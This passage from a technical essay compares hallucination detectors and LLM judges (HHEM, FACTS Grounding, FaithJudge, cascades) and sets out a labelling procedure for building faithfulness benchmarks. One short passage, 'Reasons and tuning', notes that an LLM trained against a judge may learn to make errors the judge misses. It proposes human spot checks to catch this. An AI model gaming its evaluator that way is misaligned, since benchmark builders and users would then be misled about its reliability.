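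Such training has to cover every task in the benchmark. Volodichev and colleagues also tuned several published detectors on one of HaluBench's six sources and tested them on the other five. The score of one detector, Lookback Lens, fell by an average of 0.15 to 0.51, no better than guessing. None of the detectors in this test scored above 0.53 on FinanceBench's questions about company accounts, whatever they had been tuned on.

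Traditional fact-checkers also do poorly on research reports. *DeepFact* gives an accuracy of 83.4% for its own verification agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker.

### Equal accuracy can give very different rates

Liu and colleagues' results on RAGTruth include three judges with almost the same balanced accuracy. People had labelled 35% of the 2,675 responses as hallucinated. The last column, calculated from the error rates, is the hallucination rate that each judge would report:

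| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Reported hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 68.5% | 96.8% | 26% |
| Jev | 82.5% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 94.1% | 71.2% | 52% |

Two leaderboards could use equally accurate judges and still publish hallucination rates that differ by a factor of two, because the judges make different kinds of error. Perplexity Decider, like HHEM, passes many hallucinated responses and raises few false alarms. GPT-6 Sol misses fewer hallucinations but raises more false alarms. Some of those false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, so its true specificity could be higher than 71%.

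A benchmark builder who knows a small classifier's recall can correct for it, so low recall alone does not rule out using the classifier. Low recall becomes a serious problem when recall differs between LLMs, or when it is so low that the correction produces very wide margins of error.

Liu and colleagues didn't test HHEM, and Volodichev and colleagues didn't test any large LLM as a judge. But the 2026 evidence shows that decision models are now an alternative to small classifiers and LLM judges. They are about as accurate as GPT-6 Sol on this task and cost very little. On other tasks, the best decision model trailed GPT-6 Sol by 4 points at spotting contradictions within a text and by 8 points at judging whether a response had followed its instructions.

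### FACTS Grounding uses several LLM judges

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark is close to what a broad benchmark would need. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts written by people, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. The requests include question answering, summarising and rewriting. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. Google keeps half the prompts private so that developers can't prepare for them.

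Jacovi and colleagues used three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) instead of specialised classifiers because the classifiers either read only short inputs or can't do the reasoning that some responses require.

Each judge reads the whole prompt and the response, and accepts the response only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The share of responses that a judge accepts is its score for the LLM, and the benchmark averages the judges' scores. A second check catches responses that dodge the request. For example, an LLM asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this response, but the response doesn't explain the fall, so the benchmark counts it as inaccurate.

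A benchmark with a small classifier could copy this second check by having an LLM screen the responses before HHEM scores them.

The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, dates from December 2025. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. The benchmark is now one of four in a suite. The other three test how well models answer questions about images, recall facts from memory and use web search.

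To choose the judges, Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. Their figures imply that 68 of the responses were ungrounded, and give these rates:

| Judge | Instructions | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | v1 | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | v1 | 28% | 93% |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | v2 | 68% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | v2 | 49% | 83% |

The two chosen judges have balanced accuracies of only 70% and 66%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 caught 46, so an LLM judge can miss about half of them. An LLM judge's accuracy therefore depends on the text being judged as much as HHEM's does. Cheng and colleagues picked the best of 13 combinations using the same 320 responses, so these figures are slightly inflated.

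The judges' results depended heavily on their instructions. A slight change in wording raised GPT-5's recall from 28% to 68% and lowered its specificity by 20 points. When Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for version 1, GPT-4o's recall ranged from 2% to 82%. Anyone who edits an LLM judge's prompt therefore needs to validate the judge again, even if the LLM stays the same.

Given the judges' error rates, an LLM whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78% on the leaderboard, and one whose responses were all ungrounded would still score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, which is close to the score for fully grounded responses. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%, which is below the score for fully ungrounded ones. These two models may have lost points for dodging requests, or the judges may have caught a larger share of their errors than of those in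 the test. The test included only 68 ungrounded responses, so the estimated recall of each judge could be off by 11 or 12 points.

The leaderboard gives a margin of error of about ±2 points for most of the LLMs. Random variation in which 1,719 prompts were chosen would produce roughly that margin by itself, so the margin doesn't include the judges' errors.

### FaithJudge shows the judge labelled examples

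Tamber and colleagues designed FaithJudge to make an LLM judge more accurate by giving it human labels for other summaries of the same source. To judge a new summary of the "Hourglass" passage, for example, the LLM receives the passage, several other LLMs' summaries of it, and the annotators' notes on which words are unsupported and why, including GPT-4o's mistake about the album. It then decides whether the new summary contains a hallucination.

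This helps because LLMs often make similar mistakes on the same passage and the notes show how strict the annotators were. On FaithBench, seeing the labels for the other nine summaries raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. Even Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.9% with them. With more examples, recall improved markedly and specificity fell only slightly.

Tamber and colleagues then added RAGTruth's three tasks. They compared FaithJudge with one of the prompts from FACTS Grounding, using o3-mini both times:

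| Task | FACTS prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth answers | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth descriptions of data | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| FaithBench summaries, including borderline cases | 65.2% | 77.6% |

Its accuracy is much more even across tasks than HHEM's, which makes FaithJudge the most promising of these methods for a small, fixed benchmark.

FaithJudge needs labelled responses for every source. Labelling ten summaries for each of the 7,731 articles on Vectara's leaderboard would require more than 77,000 labels. FaithJudge's leaderboard has only 511 sources, so small differences in rank mean little. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, is ahead of GPT-4o by five responses. Tamber and colleagues also left out RAGTruth sources for which no LLM had hallucinated, so the leaderboard's rates overstate how often LLMs hallucinate on typical sources.

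The labelled examples will become outdated too. They contain errors made by LLMs from 2023 and 2024, and a newer LLM may make mistakes unlike any of them on the same passage. FaithJudge already flags too few summaries by some of the LLMs in FaithBench, including Mistral and Qwen models.

### Do judges favour their own text?

HHEM doesn't generate text, so it can't favour its own output, but it may still favour some LLMs over others, for instance if their style resembles the supported examples in its training data. A small classifier can also inherit an LLM's judgements. This may have happened with MiniCheck, because GPT-4 labelled much of MiniCheck's training data.

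Tamber and colleagues tested three LLMs as both judges and contestants on the 511 sources. Each cell gives the number of responses that the judge flagged:

| LLM being judged | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

None of the judges ranked itself first, so there is no sign of strong self-preference. The bigger problem is that the judges differ in strictness. o3-mini's hallucination rate is 6% when Gemini judges it and 18% when Llama does. Every judge ranked Llama last, but they disagreed on the order of the other two.

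The four highest scores on FACTS Grounding v2 belong to Gemini and GPT models, and its judges are a Gemini model and a GPT model. Version 1 also had a Claude judge, and dropping it removed one safeguard against bias. This overlap between judges and top scorers doesn't prove bias, because the top-scoring models may be better, and several other GPT models scored poorly.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had GPT-5.1 judge its own answers, which it had written using documents retrieved in different ways. Switching the judge to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the faithfulness scores but not the ranking of the four main set-ups. A third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed only moderately with GPT-5.1 on 220 examples (kappa 0.35). Levy and colleagues therefore rely on rankings instead of exact scores. That is safer in their study than on an LLM leaderboard,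 because GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers, so any bias towards its own writing would have raised every set-up's score.

### Reasons and tuning

HHEM's score doesn't show which claim failed, so neither a reader nor the LLM's developer can check the verdict quickly. An LLM judge can quote the words at fault and explain the problem. Atasoy and colleagues prompted their judges for an explanation and the shortest possible quotation, so that human reviewers could go straight to the disputed words.

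An LLM's explanation may be wrong, though. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) introduces HALUCHECK, a benchmark in English and another language that tests whether LLMs can find the exact words at fault, correct them, and identify the step where an agent first went wrong. Current LLMs could detect some hallucinations but were limited at all three tasks. Classifiers that label each token, such as LettuceDetect, also show where the problem is, so a builder who needs locations but not explanations doesn't have to use an LLM.

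Tuning is harder to prevent. An LLM trained to score well on HHEM-2.1-Open may become more faithful, or it may learn to make errors that HHEM misses.

An LLM judge offers limited protection, since developers can train against it too if they know the model and the prompt. Keeping the sources private helps, but doesn't stop an LLM from learning the judge's general tendencies. A better safeguard is to have people check some of the responses the judge has passed. If an LLM has learned to fool the judge, that sample will contain hallucinations even though the LLM's official hallucination rate is low.

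### Mixed designs

A common idea is to run a cheap detector on every response and send only the flagged ones to a stronger judge. This removes false alarms but can't recover anything the detector missed. In the Zanzibar study, for example, GPT-5 could sort the responses Lynx had flagged, but estimating what Lynx had missed required a separate sample of the answers it had passed.

The estimates below combine HHEM-2.1-Open's results on RAGTruth's 900 test summaries with GPT-6 Sol's error rates on RAGTruth as a whole. They assume the two detectors' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic.

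| Design | Recall | Specificity | Share sent to GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM on whole summaries | 32% | 97% | None |
| The same, then GPT-6 Sol on flagged summaries | 30% | 99% | 10% |
| HHEM on split claims, then GPT-6 Sol on flagged summaries | 81% | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol alone | 94% | 71% | 100% |

When HHEM checks whole summaries, it passes two-thirds of the hallucinated ones, so the stronger judge adds little. Splitting summaries into claims fixes this, but it sends more than half of the summaries to GPT-6 Sol and requires another LLM to do the splitting. A first filter should have very high recall, even if it raises many false alarms, so HHEM at its usual cut-off is a poor choice.

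A confidence cascade instead sends a case to another judge when the first is unsure. Liu and colleagues had the best decision model judge every response, then sent the least confident verdicts to the second-best model and, if necessary, the third. On RAGTruth, the best cascade used only two models. Its balanced accuracy was 84.6%, about 2 percentage points above both Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol, and it cost a few per cent as much as GPT-6 Sol. Using separate data to choose the share of cases to send on lowered the cascades' accuracy by at most half a point.

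The method depends on a judge being less confident when it is wrong. GPT-6 Sol would make a poor first stage because its reported confidence was at least 90% in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

Voting gave less consistent results. Two weak judges can outvote a good one if they make the same mistake. A majority vote of three decision models was less accurate on RAGTruth than the best model alone. In FaithJudge, a vote of three LLMs reached 88.0% balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's summaries, compared with 84.9% for the best single judge, but only 83.8% on answers, compared with 85.4% for o3-mini alone.

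A second judge is also useful for checking conclusions, even if its verdicts don't enter the score. The builder should compare individual verdicts and rankings, because two judges can agree on the average rate and still disagree about many responses. In Chaganti's study, HHEM and an NLI model disagreed about a quarter of the cited claims.

### A procedure for benchmark builders

None of these judges is accurate enough to use on a new benchmark without first being tested on it. Before testing, the benchmark's builder should write down what counts as a hallucination, with rules for benign additions, refusals and hedged guesses. Responses that don't answer the request need a separate label, because otherwise a change in how often an LLM refuses will look like a change in faithfulness.

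The next step is to label a sample of responses for each combination of task and LLM. Suppose an LLM has written 1,000 summaries and the detector has flagged 88. The builder could pick 25 flagged and 175 passed summaries at random. At least two people should label each one without seeing the detector's verdict, then discuss their disagreements. Difficult material may need more than one round. In *DeepFact*, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9% after three additional rounds of revision.

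Suppose the labellers find hallucinations in 18 of the 25 flagged summaries (72%) and 26 of the 175 passed ones (14.9%). Applied to all 1,000 summaries, these shares give about 63 hallucinations among the flagged summaries and 135 among the passed ones. Recall is then 63 out of 198, or 32%, and specificity is 97%. Calculating recall directly from the 200 labels would give 18 out of 44, or 41%, which is wrong because the sample has a higher proportion of flagged summaries than the full set.

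A builder who wants to change the cut-off should choose it on one half of the labelled sample and measure recall and specificity on the other half. For ranking LLMs, a sensible cut-off is the one that maximises recall plus specificity, because differences in the true rate then show up most clearly. The builder should use the same cut-off for every LLM on a given task and fix it before looking at the ranking.

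The labels also give a corrected hallucination rate, which in the example is 198 in 1,000, or about 20%, although the detector flagged only 8.8%. For an LLM without labels, the builder can use the error formula with recall and specificity from other LLMs on the same task, but should mark the result as less certain. If recall differs widely among the labelled LLMs, it is better not to publish a corrected rate for the others.

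The corrected rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. Without a detector, 200 randomly chosen labels would give a margin of 5.5 points, and about 240 would match the detector's margin, so this detector saves very little work. A detector with 90% recall and 90% specificity would reduce the margin to about 3.3 points with 100 labels from each group, which would otherwise take about 550 labels. A more accurate judge can therefore save enough on labelling to cover its own cost.

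At this rate, testing twenty LLMs on four tasks would take 16,000 labels. Averaging an LLM's results over four equally weighted tasks would halve the margin to about 2.5 points, which is still too wide to separate LLMs with similar rates. A benchmark builder who can't collect that many labels could label only the leading LLMs and put the rest in broad groups.

The published margins should account for both chance in the choice of sources and uncertainty about the judge's errors. One way to calculate them is the bootstrap, which Liu and colleagues used to compare judges. It repeatedly draws a new set of sources from the original ones, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates every corrected rate using those sources' labels. All the LLMs' responses to a source should stay together, so that a difficult article affects every LLM. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences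 between two LLMs gives the margin. If this range includes zero, the leaderboard should show the two as tied.
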